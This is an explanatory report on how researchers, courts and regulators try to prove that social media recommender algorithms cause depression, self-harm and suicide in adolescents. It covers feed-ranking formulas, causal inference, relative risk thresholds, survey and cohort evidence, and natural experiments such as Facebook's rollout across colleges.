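# Proving that algorithms cause mental health harm: evidence from social media and its lessons for chatbots

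## What it means to say that an algorithm caused self-harm

For more than a decade, researchers have tried to establish whether social media damages the mental health of its users, especially adolescents. Courts and regulators have since taken up the question. The harms in dispute are depression, self-harm (intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the purpose) and suicide. Much of the argument is about recommender algorithms, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what will hold that user's attention. Families have sued the companies that run Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and more recently the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

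People who argue about whether algorithms cause harm are often making different claims. Some mean that using a platform harms its users, others that the platform's recommender algorithm harms them, and others that the algorithm drove someone to self-harm or suicide. A trial in which people feel better after leaving Instagram supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the ordering of posts contributed. Even if a feed does lower people's mood, it may never lead anyone to injure themselves.

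### How a recommender algorithm orders a feed

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a user scrolls through. On early Facebook and Twitter, it held posts from accounts the user followed. Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will like, share, reply to or keep watching each one.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its system than its rivals have. In the 2023 version, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts each time a user asks for the feed, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A model then estimates the probability of each of several reactions to each post: a reply, a like, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a video view, a negative response. The software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

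score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.8. A post with a 50% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.6, so it ranks lower even though it is more likely to be liked. The probabilities are predictions, but the company sets the weights by judging what each reaction is worth. X kept this scheme in its 2026 release, which uses a single large neural network to make the predictions.

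A recommender algorithm predicts how a user will react to a post largely from how similar users reacted to similar posts, which is why *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls such systems "actuarial". TikTok explains, for example, that if someone else has engaged with two of the videos you engaged with, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video that person watched. The viewing habits of other distressed users can therefore become the best available basis for predicting what a distressed user will engage with next.

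Companies measure engagement differently. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists likes, reactions, reshares and comments for Facebook and expected watch time for YouTube. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. Narayanan explains that companies rely on engagement because they can measure it immediately. A company may want contented users who return for years, but it cannot trace that result back to a single post. The drawback for mental health is that an engagement score doesn't measure how users felt afterwards, so someone who watches a bleak video to the end out of curiosity counts the same as someone who watches it in despair.

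### The three links

A full claim that this ranking caused an injury must show that the algorithm delivered the exposure, that the exposure worsened the person's mental state, and that this state led to self-harm. The exposure may be a run of harmful posts or hours spent scrolling a well-targeted feed instead of sleeping.

Each link needs its own evidence. Researchers can open test accounts and record what the algorithm recommends, but this doesn't show how the recommendations affect a person's mood. They can pay volunteers to change their feeds for a month and then measure mood, but few such studies are large enough to measure something as uncommon as self-harm. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people to a suspected cause of suicide. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, gives this ethical limit as the reason most studies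 of harmful exposures are observational rather than experimental.

The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture that still frames most arguments of this kind, that the decisive question is whether changing the exposure changes how often the harm occurs. If a platform switched off its recommender algorithm for a million randomly chosen users and self-harm among them fell, nobody would need to prove each link in the chain separately. Without such a result, the case depends on all three links and is only as strong as the weakest.

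### Caused, compared with what?

Under the usual definition of a cause in medicine, an exposure affects a person if their outcome differs from the one they would have had, at the same time, under some other condition (Höfler, 2005, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*). Researchers can never observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, for an individual, so they estimate it from other people. They also have to choose the other condition, and for social media there are at least three candidates.

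In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 60 self-harm during a year on an ordinary ranked feed. Suppose that 52 would have done so without access to the platform, 58 with a feed in time order, and 50 with the ranked feed but no harmful posts. Then the platform accounts for 8 cases, the ranking for 2 and the harmful posts for 10. A company that says its algorithm did little harm and a parent who says the app did a great deal could therefore both be right.

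Comparing the platform with no platform measures the combined effect of the feed, private messages, friends, notifications, and giving up whatever the teenager would otherwise have done with the time. The effect also depends on how many people leave. The standard calculation works only if one person's exposure does not affect other people's outcomes. Höfler gives contagious disease as a case where this fails, and social media seems to be another. A girl who quits while her classmates stay on may lose her social life, which would not happen if the whole class quit.

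Comparing a ranked feed with one in time order comes closer to isolating the effect of the ranking. Time order is neutral only in a limited sense, although *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society? (2023)*, a simulation study, treats it as the neutral baseline, as many researchers do. It is also a rule that favours whoever posts most often, and a teenager who follows accounts devoted to self-harm will still see their posts. The comparison barely makes sense on TikTok, where the main feed depends so little on whom the user follows that there is no obvious set of posts to put in order.

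Removing only the harmful posts while keeping the ranking algorithm tests the effect of the content. A small intervention may have a large effect here. In a simulation in Narayanan's essay, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. This comparison also matters legally in the United States, where a law called Section 230 shields online services from liability as publishers of what others post. Plaintiffs there therefore try to show harm from design features, such as endless scrolling, that would remain if the posts were different.

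### When distress shapes the feed

In many surveys, heavy users of social media report more depression than light users, but this could happen in several ways without the platform causing any of the depression. Confounding means that a third factor produces both the exposure and the harm. For example, a teenager whose parents are divorcing may spend more time on the phone and also become depressed. Researchers adjust for the factors they have measured, but people in these studies choose their own exposure, and Höfler warns that some of their reasons usually go unmeasured. Reverse causation, which Hill described as the question of "which is the cart and which the horse?", means that the harm leads to the exposure, as when depressed people withdraw from company and scroll instead.

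Both problems are old. Smokers also choose to smoke, but a feed, unlike a cigarette, changes to suit the user's state of mind. According to the trade site Social Media Today, X's current system bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, so the feed changes with the user's latest interests. A heavy user can engage with 128 posts in a short time, so a bad week may be enough to fill the feed with sad posts. The user's exposure to sad posts then closely tracks the illness, whether or not the posts do any harm.

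Statistical adjustment is difficult here, for a reason Höfler explains for exposures that vary over time. Suppose that Sunday's feed makes a boy a little sadder on Monday, and that his sadness on Monday brings him a darker feed on Tuesday. A researcher who wants to measure the feed's effect on his mood by Wednesday must decide whether to adjust for Monday's mood. If she compares him only with boys who were equally sad on Monday, she leaves out the part of Sunday's effect that worked through Monday's mood. If she ignores Monday's mood, she attributes to the feed sadness that he brought to it. The epidemiologist James Robins developed many of the methods for separating the two, but they require repeated measurements of both mood and feed, and the platforms hold the records of what each person saw. Narayanan judged in 2023 that researchers were "not close" to being able to observe and explain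 these feedback loops fully.

Even if a person's distress led the algorithm to show them posts about self-harm, those posts may have deepened the distress, so reverse causation is not a complete defence. The causal question is then how much worse the person became than they would have been with a feed that did not respond to their mood.

### Harm in general and harm to one person

Lawyers and epidemiologists, the scientists who study patterns of disease in populations, distinguish general from specific causation. General causation means that a product can cause a kind of harm in people at large, and specific causation means that it caused that harm in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) treats epidemiology as evidence of general causation, since its data come from groups. A plaintiff in a complex product case normally needs to prove both.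 Judge Denise Cote observed in *In re Acetaminophen* (2023), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, that all fifty states require some evidence of general causation in such cases, and she took up that issue first.

Moving from general to specific causation is hard for any condition with many causes. *Epidemiological evidence in law* examines a judgment in which South Korea's Supreme Court distinguished diseases with one clear cause from "non-specific" diseases, which arise from a mixture of genes, habits and surroundings. The court held that, for non-specific diseases, a proven statistical link shows a raised risk but does not by itself show what made one person ill. Depression and self-harm clearly belong in the non-specific group.

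The usual checklist for general causation comes from Hill's lecture. Epidemiologists call its nine items the Bradford Hill criteria, although the Milbank Memorial Fund notes that he never used the word "criteria."

1. Strength: the harm is much more common among exposed people.
2. Consistency: different investigators, in different places and with different methods, find the same association.
3. Specificity: the exposure goes with one particular harm, not with every kind of trouble.
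4. Temporality: the exposure came before the harm.
5. Biological gradient: more exposure brings more harm.
6. Plausibility: a known mechanism could connect the two.
7. Coherence: a causal reading does not conflict with what is already known about the condition.
8. Experiment: when somebody removes or reduces the exposure, the harm becomes less frequent.
9. Analogy: a similar exposure is already known to cause a similar harm.

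Hill meant these as ways of asking whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect, not as a scorecard, and he said that none of them was indispensable. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and he thought that any hidden factor big enough to explain such a gap would be easy to spot. For coronary thrombosis, the rate among smokers was at most double, and he conceded that exercise, diet or something else that goes along with smoking might be the real cause. Most associations between social media and mental health are of this smaller kind.

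Hill also warned that consistent results can be wrong. He imagined a study that asks ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and compares them with hernia patients. A man with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital even if his wife has just left him, whereas a man with a hernia can put it off, so crises will seem to cause ulcers. Repeating the study exactly will reproduce the error. In the same way, a hundred surveys that ask teenagers about their screen time and mood in one sitting may agree and still share a flaw. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different kinds of study.

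### From relative risk to a probability

Courts have sometimes bridged the gap between population and person with arithmetic. The relative risk (RR) is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable people without the exposure. If 100 cases would have occurred anyway and 150 occurred, the RR is 1.5, and 50 of the 150 are extra. Pick one of the 150 at random and the chance that it is an extra case is 50 in 150. In general:

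probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 1 − 1/RR

| Relative risk | Cases for every 100 expected | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

An RR above 2 thus gives a probability above one half, which a civil claimant normally has to show. A federal court in California used this reasoning in 1982, in a case about swine flu vaccination and a nerve disorder. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's collection of such rulings, includes the case.

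Most studies of social media report a shift in average scores on a symptom questionnaire rather than an RR. They give the shift in standard deviations (σ), the usual unit for the spread of scores, and converting it to an RR takes assumptions. If scores follow a bell curve and the exposure raises everyone's score by 0.1σ, a small shift, then the share of people above a cutoff that 10% would otherwise exceed rises to about 11.9%. This gives an RR of 1.19 and a probability of causation of 16%. For a more severe cutoff, which only 1% would otherwise exceed, the RR is about 1.3 and the probability 23%. Small average shifts do add cases at the severe end, but under these assumptions the probability of causation is still well below one half.

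The formula can understate the share of cases that an exposure caused, however, which works against claimants. As Greenland and Robins (1988) explained in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, it counts only the cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. It misses people who would have become ill during the study anyway, but whom the exposure made ill sooner. The paper gives the example of a group of people exposed to radiation, with 24 cases of leukaemia over 20 years where 18 were expected. The formula gives 6 in 24, or 25%. That is correct if the radiation caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18 patients. But if it brought every case forward by five years, it harmed all 24 patients and the true figure is 100%. The totals are the same in both scenarios, so a larger study would not help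 to distinguish between them.

A girl might have her first depressive episode at 14 because of what she saw online, when she would otherwise have had it at 17. A study that counts episodes up to age 18 would find no harm, because it would count one episode in either case. According to Höfler, however, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would have happened later or not at all without it.

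Defence lawyers answer that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks within particular periods after exposure, so that earlier onset would show up as a raised risk in the early years (Schachtman Law, *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy*, 2015). This recovers some of the missing cases but not all of them, as another of Greenland and Robins's examples shows. In it, an exposure halves every person's remaining life, and lifetimes are spread so that the death rate stays constant over time. The exposed group's death rate is then twice the other group's in every period, however short, so the formula gives 50% even though the exposure shortened every life.

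So 1 − 1/RR is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate, and an RR below 2 does not show that a given claimant was probably unharmed by the exposure. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* reaches the same conclusion about the threshold. But this objection does not give claimants an alternative number, because estimating how many cases an exposure hastened requires a model of how the illness develops, and Höfler notes that such models are rarely available.

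Even the floor holds only under three conditions. The RR must be causal, free of the confounding and feedback described above. The claimant must resemble the people in the study. The exposure must also never protect anyone, which is a safer assumption for radiation than for social media. If a platform causes 30 cases of self-harm and prevents 30 others by putting isolated teenagers in touch with support, the RR is 1 and the formula gives zero.

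### Different tests of proof

Scientists and civil courts have different standards for what counts as enough evidence. Scientists who test for statistical significance calculate how often chance would produce data at least as extreme as theirs if the exposure had no effect. By convention, they reject chance as the explanation if the answer is less than one time in twenty. Hill warned that such tests address only the role of chance. A significant association may still be confounded. Civil courts ask whether the claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%.

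That standard sets how sure a court must be, and a separate one sets how large a part the defendant must have played. Many US states ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed materially to the harm, even if other causes did too. A Los Angeles jury applied this test in 2026 in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. An English inquest, which is a coroner's inquiry into a death, considers whether something probably made a more than minimal contribution to the death. The coroner took this approach to the online material that 14-year-old Molly Russell had seen. Neither test requires the sole or main cause, so a contribution too small to double anyone's risk is not automatically excluded.

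Regulators generally focus on preventing future harm. They ask whether a company could foresee a risk to its users and took reasonable steps to reduce it, and they may not need to identify anyone the product has injured. Solid evidence that an algorithm delivers dangerous material to children can therefore provide much of the proof they need, even while scientists still disagree about how many of those children it harms.

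## Surveys, cohort studies and death records

Most of what researchers know about social media and mental health comes from observing people without intervening. Some teams surveyed thousands of teenagers once. Others ran cohort studies, which question the same people repeatedly over several years, and a few examined the records of young people who had died by suicide. They measured hours spent on social media, compulsive use, and seeing posts about self-harm. People who spend more hours on social media have slightly worse mental health on average. The associations for compulsive use and self-harm posts look stronger but are harder to interpret, because people who use an app compulsively or see many such posts are more likely to have been unwell already.

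### Hours of use

For years, researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same surveys. A large survey may contain two dozen questions about mood and several about screens, and the analyst chooses which to use, how to combine them and what to adjust for. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to run every analysis a reasonable researcher might have chosen, a method called specification curve analysis. They used three surveys, conducted between 2007 and 2016, that covered 355,358 adolescents in total.

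Orben, in *Improving Transparency*, the version of the study in her thesis, counted 372 reasonable analyses for one American survey, 40,966 for another and more than 600 million for Britain's Millennium Cohort Study, of which she ran about 20,000. Each analysis produced a β, which here means the difference in well-being, in standard deviations, between teenagers whose technology use differs by one standard deviation. A negative β means that heavier users felt worse. These are the medians:

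| Survey | All technology | Social media only | All technology, no controls | All technology, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | −0.035 | not asked separately | −0.035 | −0.034 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | −0.005 | −0.031 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | −0.032 | −0.056 | −0.068 | −0.005 |

Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which the authors judged too small to justify a change in policy. In the British data, which have the best background information, most of the association disappeared once Orben controlled for factors such as household income, the mother's psychological distress and closeness to parents. The median association was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being and practically zero when their parents rated it. Parents may miss their children's distress, or teenagers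 in a low mood may give gloomier answers to every question, including the ones about screens.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues later reanalysed the same surveys. They reproduced the original result, then changed four of the choices behind it. They separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. They stopped one questionnaire with many subscales from dominating the results, and they dropped controls that might be mediators (steps on the path from social media to harm). Among girls, the median β for social media was now between −0.11 and −0.24, a stronger association with mental health than they found for binge drinking or hard drug use.

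Surveys can't easily settle the argument over which factors to control for, because a factor such as closeness to parents may be both a cause and a result of a girl's social media use.

The two camps also described the size of the association differently, and "explains only a few per cent" and "doubles the risk" can describe the same data. A β of −0.2 explains only 4% of the variation in well-being (the square of 0.2). Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that 10% of all girls fall below some threshold for poor mental health. With the same β, about 13.5% of girls one standard deviation above the average in social media use fall below the threshold, against 6.5% of girls one standard deviation below the average, so the heavier users have twice the risk. With a β of −0.04, the figures are 10.7% and 9.3%. The important disagreement is over which β is right and how much of it is causal.

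### Which comes first

Cohort studies can at least show whether social media use or symptoms came first. Researchers typically test whether a teenager's use in one year predicts symptoms in the next, after accounting for existing symptoms, and then run the same test in the other direction. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist and Haidt's most prominent critic, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2024 that early symptoms "may predict later social-media use, but not the other way around." *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a reply in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reviews the three studies Odgers relied on and three she did not cite.

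Odgers's best evidence is a study by Heffer and colleagues of 597 Canadian schoolchildren, surveyed twice, one year apart. Among girls, depression predicted later social media use, but use did not predict later depression. Among boys, the estimated effect of use on later depression was slightly larger than the girls' estimate for depression on later use. It missed statistical significance only because its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, began at exactly zero. Puukko and colleagues followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents for six years and found that depressive symptoms predicted small increases in use but not the reverse. However, they asked about messaging, sharing and following friends, not hours of use. The third source, a review of 226 studies by Hancock and colleagues, found no significant effect on distress in either direction in its longitudinal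 studies. This counts against Odgers's claim about direction and doesn't support Haidt's position either.

By contrast, Riehm and colleagues studied 6,595 American adolescents and found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had 1.6 times the risk of later anxiety, depression and similar problems (confidence interval 1.11 to 2.31), compared with those who spent none. The researchers adjusted for mental health in the first year, measured social media use in the second and the outcome in the third, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a drop in mood between the first and second surveys led some teenagers to use social media more.

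Nagata and colleagues (2025) compared children with themselves over time, using data on more than 10,000 American children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later (β of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years), and symptoms did not predict later use. This design controls for everything about a child that stays constant, such as family history, but not for a change in the same year, such as the start of bullying. After Babel also counts a study by Grund and Luciana as showing that use comes first. By After Babel's own account, however, Grund and Luciana tested only whether earlier psychological problems predicted later use. They found that emotional problems did not, which weakens Odgers's case but does not establish Haidt's.

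Age may explain some of the disagreement. For *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, researchers in Melbourne surveyed 1,195 young people every year. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every 100 (interval 2.7 to 9.9) had high depressive symptoms the following year than among similar teenagers who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risks for every outcome, including self-harm, were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

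What people do online and how they react to it may matter more than how long they spend there. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) found that depressive symptoms increased more in early adolescents whose mood reacted strongly when they compared themselves with people who seemed better off. Social media use did not predict the increases. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026) tracked adolescents for 100 days and found negative effects for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram but positive or no effects for Snapchat and WhatsApp. For 13.6% of the adolescents, social media harmed one aspect of mental health while it improved another.

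That contrast between platforms is the closest evidence about recommender algorithms that studies of time spent on apps provide, since TikTok, YouTube and Instagram rank posts from strangers, while WhatsApp mainly carries messages between people who know each other. The evidence is still weak because the two groups of apps also differ in how much video they show and how much users compare themselves with others.

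### Compulsive use

The association is considerably larger when researchers ask how hard people find it to stop. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), by Yunyu Xiao of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues, followed 4,285 children from the same American cohort, who were 10 on average at the start. In the second, third and fourth years of follow-up, the children rated statements such as "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more." A statistical model grouped them by how their answers changed. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *JAMA Study Links Addictive Screen Use to Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*, about 5% of the children reported suicidal behaviour in the fourth year, ranging from preparations to attempts, and nearly 18% reported suicidal thoughts.

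Children whose compulsive use of social media rose over the years had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of children whose use stayed low (interval 1.61 to 2.85). For those whose compulsive use reached a high peak, the ratio was 2.39 (1.66 to 3.43). Under the formula 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, the probabilities of causation are 53% and 58%, which would be enough for a civil court if compulsive use caused the difference.

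There are good reasons to doubt that addictive use caused all of the extra suicidal behaviour. The researchers measured use up to the fourth year and suicidal behaviour in the fourth year, so a child who became depressed in the third year and then began using the phone compulsively would have been in the "increasing" group. Some of the questionnaire statements also come close to measuring distress. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time* quotes one about playing video games to forget one's problems, which a child without problems has little reason to endorse. Children from poorer families and those with unmarried parents were more likely to be in the high-use groups. The researchers adjusted their models, but they could account only for factors they had measured.

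Of the three kinds of screen use, compulsive gaming was associated with the largest difference in anxious and depressive symptoms, about 0.2 standard deviations. Most games have no feed of recommended posts, so something other than social media algorithms must explain at least part of the pattern.

Xiao and colleagues also found that total screen time at the start of the study predicted none of the outcomes, which both hospitals' summaries present as a main finding. But the comparison used screen time at about age 10 and compulsive use measured up to the year of the outcome. A fairer test would measure both at the same ages.

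Researchers do not agree on how many users are compulsive. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classed 27% of the 1,590 TikTok users it surveyed as highly likely to be addicted. In Xiao's cohort, about 40% of children had high or rising scores for social media. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), would reserve "addiction" for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives. The figures depend on where researchers set the cutoff on a questionnaire. These questionnaires also measure a user's state without showing its cause, which could be a well-targeted feed, loneliness or both.

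### Posts about self-harm

Other studies measure exposure to the posts themselves. *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (Arendt, Scherr and Romer, 2019) surveyed 729 American adults aged 18 to 29, most of them women, in May 2018 and again a month later. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram reported more suicidal thoughts, self-harm and emotional disturbance, and exposure by the first survey predicted worse outcomes in the second. The association held after the researchers controlled for exposure to similar content from other sources.

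The two surveys establish the order of events, but over only one month, and participants' earlier troubles may have led them to such posts. However, 80% of those exposed said they had come across the posts by accident, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Images of Self-Harm on Instagram Can Lead to Similar Behavior*, and 59% found them disturbing. This makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the recommender algorithm was responsible. An accidental encounter might come from a friend's post or an innocent search, and users usually can't tell.

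In more recent surveys, people report directly how the posts affected them. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* covers 3,549 people, just over half of whom had seen such content. It worsened the mood of most of those people, and a minority said they had harmed themselves as a result. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of about 5,290 people, reports far higher figures. About 83% had seen self-harm content they had not searched for, and about three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said it had led them to injure themselves more severely. However, nearly all respondents had such a history, so the results describe people already at risk. More than half of all respondents said the effect depended on how they were feeling at the time.

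People answering these surveys cannot know how they would have fared without the posts, so their answers about the posts' effects are opinions. But they are often open about both harm and benefit. In *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality*, a British survey of 713 people, about a fifth said online content had contributed to a suicide attempt, and about three in ten said it had sometimes prevented one.

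Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, found the same mixture in their review of 19 studies. Some studies pointed to harms, such as making self-harm seem normal, and others to benefits, such as support and encouragement to seek help. The reviewers summarised the studies in words rather than combining them into one estimate, so the review gives no relative risk that a court or regulator could use.

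### Young people who died

Suicide is too rare to study in most cohorts, so some researchers start from the deaths. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) identified all 595 deaths by suicide among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK from 2014 to 2016, and obtained inquest recordings or other official reports on 544. In 128 of them, or 24%, the reports mentioned at least one of four online experiences: searching for information about methods, visiting websites that may have encouraged suicide, posting suicidal thoughts, or suffering online bullying. Searching was the most common, in 13% of the deaths. These experiences were more common among girls than boys, and among young people who had previously harmed themselves, lost someone close or been socially isolated.

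The 24% is probably too low. The researchers counted online activity as absent if a report did not mention it, and the records of only 41 of the 416 young people in that group state that someone searched their devices and found nothing of concern. Police who searched a phone in 2015 may also have paid no attention to social media feeds.

Even a perfect count couldn't establish causation, because the study had no control group. Rodway and colleagues note that 23% of young adults in a general population survey reported some suicide-related use of the internet. The two figures rest on different definitions and methods, so they don't show that the young people who died were no more exposed than anyone else, but they illustrate why a share of deaths doesn't measure risk. The researchers explain that a fair comparison would require equally detailed interviews with the families of living teenagers,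 and that these families tend to refuse or answer differently.

Three of the four experiences are things the young person did, and the fourth is something other people did to them. The study had no category for posts that appeared unasked in a feed, and the study period ended before TikTok launched outside China. Searching for methods is also more plausibly a sign that someone was already suicidal than the original cause of their suicidal thoughts, though what they found may still have made a death more likely. The study is therefore good evidence that the internet often figures in the last months of suicidal young people, but it provides almost no evidence about recommender algorithms.

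### The rise in adolescent distress

Haidt also makes a larger claim about whole populations, in work with his colleague Zach Rausch and in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Anxiety, depression and self-harm among adolescents rose sharply in several Western countries in the early 2010s, as their social lives moved onto smartphones and social media. In *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt points to a rise from about 2012 in five English-speaking countries. He thinks social media fits the timing, the spread across countries and the concentration among girls better than any other cause.

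Odgers and Orben have doubted that the weak association found in surveys could produce such a large rise. Suppose that 10% of girls pass some threshold for depression, and that their average social media use then rises by one standard deviation. If the association is wholly causal, about 10.9% will now pass the threshold if β is −0.05, and about 14% if β is −0.2. The smaller effect would leave most of a large rise unexplained, while the larger would account for a substantial part of it. Whether their objection holds therefore depends partly on the dispute over specification curves.

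Haidt replies that surveys of individuals underestimate the harm. On After Babel, he describes a "cohort effect" that reaches even teenagers who don't use social media. If a class moves its social life to Instagram and every girl in it becomes unhappier by the same amount, including those who stay off the app, a survey that compares users with non-users will find no difference. The logic is sound, but if weak correlations among individuals can't count against his hypothesis, strong ones aren't a good test of it either, and the evidence has to come from comparing whole groups.

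Comparisons between countries have so far not fit Haidt's argument well, at least on suicide. Rodway and colleagues cite an analysis by Padmanathan and colleagues in which youth suicide rates began to rise in the UK in 2003, before Facebook existed, and in Australia in 2009. Across high-income countries, the analysis found no link between suicide rates at ages 15 to 24 and the use of social media for more than three hours a day. This is a crude test of Haidt's argument, because suicide has many causes, there are few countries to compare, and he relies mainly on anxiety, depression and self-harm, which are far more common. Still, the early rise in the UK means that something other than social media was already increasing youth suicide there. Rodway and colleagues suggest that bullying and academic pressure may have contributed.

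Some features of the trend do fit Haidt's account. Self-harm in the UK has risen faster among girls than boys, and in 2019 the suicide rate among girls and young women under 20 in England and Wales was the highest since records began in 1981. Such a trend makes it reasonable to suspect social media, but many other things changed in the same decade, and one national curve cannot separate their effects from those of social media.

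### Why these studies rarely reach the algorithm

Studies of hours and compulsive use address the second of the three links in a full causal claim, from exposure to a worse mental state, and some also address the third, from that state to self-harm. Arendt's survey comes closer to the whole chain because it measures both exposure to particular posts and later self-harm, but it relies on people's memories of what they saw. None of these studies recorded how the posts reached the user.

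Better questions would not solve the problem, because researchers can measure the effect of ranking only if some people have a ranked feed and others don't. On today's large platforms nearly everyone has one. A teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok sees more posts than one who spends half an hour, but the algorithm chooses the posts for both. Older surveys have the opposite weakness. The data in the dispute between Orben and Przybylski and their critics end in 2016, the year Instagram stopped showing posts in time order, so the results mostly describe social media before Instagram ranked its main feed and before TikTok arrived.

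Researchers have begun to use platform records instead of relying on people's memory. Under European data protection law, users can ask a platform for their data and pass it on to researchers, which is called data donation. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* describes a two-week trial with 358 teenagers, of whom 79% handed over Instagram data and 66% TikTok data. The response was poorer in the TikTok addiction survey, where 430 of the 1,590 people signed up to donate their histories and 203 of those then dropped out. Those who remain may differ from the rest, since people with a distressing history have more reason to keep it private.

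Another method is to record the screen. For *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, software took a screenshot every five seconds while participants used their phones over 28 days, and participants answered questions about suicidal thoughts six times a day. Such data can show whether bleak posts came before or after a drop in mood on the same afternoon, whereas a cohort study has only two readings a year apart. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* tests whether AI models can detect suicidal thoughts from what is on the screen. Successful prediction would not show that the posts caused harm, because low mood also affects what appears in the feed.

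Even a complete record of what a teenager watched is not enough to isolate the algorithm's role. Researchers would need to compare it with the posts the algorithm considered but did not show, or with those a chronological feed would have shown the same person that evening. TikTok's export of a user's viewing history contains a link to each video and the time the user began watching it, but not why it appeared.

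## Natural experiments from the arrival and removal of platforms

People in surveys and cohort studies choose how much they use social media, and unhappy people may choose to use it more or less than others do. Sometimes a company's launch schedule, the location of old telephone equipment or a new law determines who has access. Economists call these events natural experiments, because they divide people into groups much as a researcher would. Facebook opened to American colleges one batch at a time, broadband reached some towns years before others, and Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in December 2025.

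### Comparing changes

Researchers usually analyse such events with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that two colleges survey their students' distress on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and that College A gains access to a new platform between the surveys while College B has to wait. The numbers here are invented:

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
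| College A (gained access) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| College B (not yet) | 24 | 28 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2 |

Distress at College A rose by 6 points, but some of that may be due to other events that year, such as a worsening job market. In the second survey, College A was 8 points worse than College B, but College A's students were already unhappier before the platform arrived. College B's rise of 4 points is an estimate of how much distress at College A would have risen without the platform. On that estimate, College A would have reached 34 instead of 36, so the platform's effect is the remaining 2 points.

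This calculation assumes that the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without the platform, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the colleges moved together in earlier years, but they can't check whether they would have continued to. If a large employer near College A closed that year, the closure, rather than the platform, might have caused the 2 points.

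### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted other colleges in stages, requiring a college email address, until it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used earlier research and archived copies of Facebook's front page to work out when 775 colleges gained access. They matched these dates to more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008. They then combined the survey's questions about recent mental health symptoms, diagnoses and treatment into one index.

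Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085σ (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15), which the researchers put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. It is equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a starting level of 25%. That is a relative risk of about 1.09, so by the formula 1 − 1/RR, the probability that Facebook caused a given student's depression would be about 8%.

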